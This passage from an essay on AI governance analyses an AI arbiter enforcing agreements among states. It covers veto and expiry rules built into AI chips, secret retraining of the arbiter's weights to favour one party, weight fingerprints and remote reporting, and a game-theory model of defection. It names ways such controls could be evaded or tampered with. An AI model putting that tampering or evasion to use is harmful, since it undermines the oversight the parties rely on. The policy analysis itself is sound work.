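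The calculation covers a single year, so it understates the harm of continuing with a faulty arbiter that A protects. It also treats the chance that E is right as fixed, but a party that can stop the arbiter just by objecting has more reason to object when the arbiter has no fault. The lapse rule would therefore probably lead to more false complaints.

A majority vote has a different danger, because three parties could keep an arbiter that was biased against the other two. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this sort of reason. For rules built into AI chips, they propose to combine a veto with a majority vote. Every major state or bloc has to sign a change to the rules. Each version expires, for example after three months, and the chips lock down if nothing replaces it. But a majority can extend the current version, so one state cannot force a lockdown by refusing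 to sign a new one.

If the five parties adopted this mixture, E could block a new version of the arbiter but could not stop the old one. The arrangement would be weakest when the arbiter needed repairs. Aarne and Petrie worry that a state could secretly find a way round the rules and then refuse to sign the update that would close the gap, leaving it the only state not bound. The parties could let a majority approve security repairs and require unanimity for everything else, but E could then argue that a particular repair was a substantive change.

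Aarne and Petrie also consider having the chips fall back on a restrictive basic set of rules after an expiry. Similarly, if E's objection left the arbiter without a certificate, it could go on gathering evidence and publishing findings but not impose penalties. Each party could also have the right to pause the arbiter for 30 days once a year while auditors investigated. That would give a party time to prove a real fault and limit a saboteur acting alone to a month's delay. If all five parties used their pauses in turn, however, they could stop the arbiter for 150 days.

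### Pressure on people and pressure on software

An AI arbiter does not need a bank account or the ability to travel, so a party could not pressure it directly with sanctions like those on judges of the International Criminal Court. But the party could threaten the engineers, auditors and suppliers the arbiter depends on, who would be as vulnerable as the judges are.

Someone with access to an AI arbiter's weights could also retrain it to favour one party, which has no counterpart in a human court. Judges under pressure can protest, as six members of the Appellate Body did in 2016. With an AI arbiter, the only sign of retraining might be a gradual change in its rulings, which could take years to notice.

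The parties could publish a digital fingerprint of the approved weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The chips could then report which version they were running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says this kind of remote reporting still needs research to meet the standard that governance would require. Until it works, secret retraining may be a greater danger than a cut-off, because everyone can see when an arbiter stops answering.

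### A party stronger than all the others

These protections all work only if the other parties, acting together, can still penalize a party that defies the arbiter. No rule would bind a party able to defeat all the others at once, because it could take back its deposit, retrain its agents and ignore any copy of the arbiter.

Patell and Guest explain that earlier good behaviour would offer little reassurance, because an aggressive state that expects to gain such power has good reason to accept limits and keep to them until it no longer needs anyone's cooperation. They think it would be difficult for a state to promise restraint credibly if everyone were certain it would gain that power, though many layers of policy and some technical breakthroughs might make it possible.

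Design can still make defection more damaging to the defector and easier to detect before any state becomes that dominant. Governments do not know whether AI will ever give one state such dominance, or which state would have it. Patell and Guest argue that this uncertainty makes restraint more feasible, because rivals need only enough reassurance to keep them from attacking first.

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rivals to show how much detection matters. Keeping an agreement is worth 1 to each side. If one side breaks it, a race begins, which ends in catastrophe for both with probability *k*. Otherwise, the side that broke the agreement wins with probability *p*. Winning is worth *W* and losing is worth nothing. Breaking the agreement is therefore worth *W*(1 − *k*)*p*, and neither side gains by breaking it if this is less than 1.

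With *W* = 1.5 and *k* = 0.1, a side would need a 74 per cent chance of winning for breaking the agreement to be worthwhile. With *W* = 2, it would need only 56 per cent. The result depends heavily on how much a government wants to dominate its rival, which no arbiter can control. But an arbiter can affect *p*, the chance of winning. If it detects a breach within days and the other side can respond at once, the side that moved first gains only a small lead.

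Aarne and Petrie think that an agreement which only verifies compliance would probably be more stable than one whose rules are built into every chip. If a state found a way around built-in rules, its rivals' chips would still be restricted while it pulled ahead. An AI arbiter with automatic powers would need a quick way to release the other parties when one of them evaded the rules. Built-in rules do slow an open departure, because a state that wanted to leave would first have to make chips without them, and the others could see this and react.

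Early warning helps only if the other parties have a response ready, which WTO members did not have while the Appellate Body's seats emptied.
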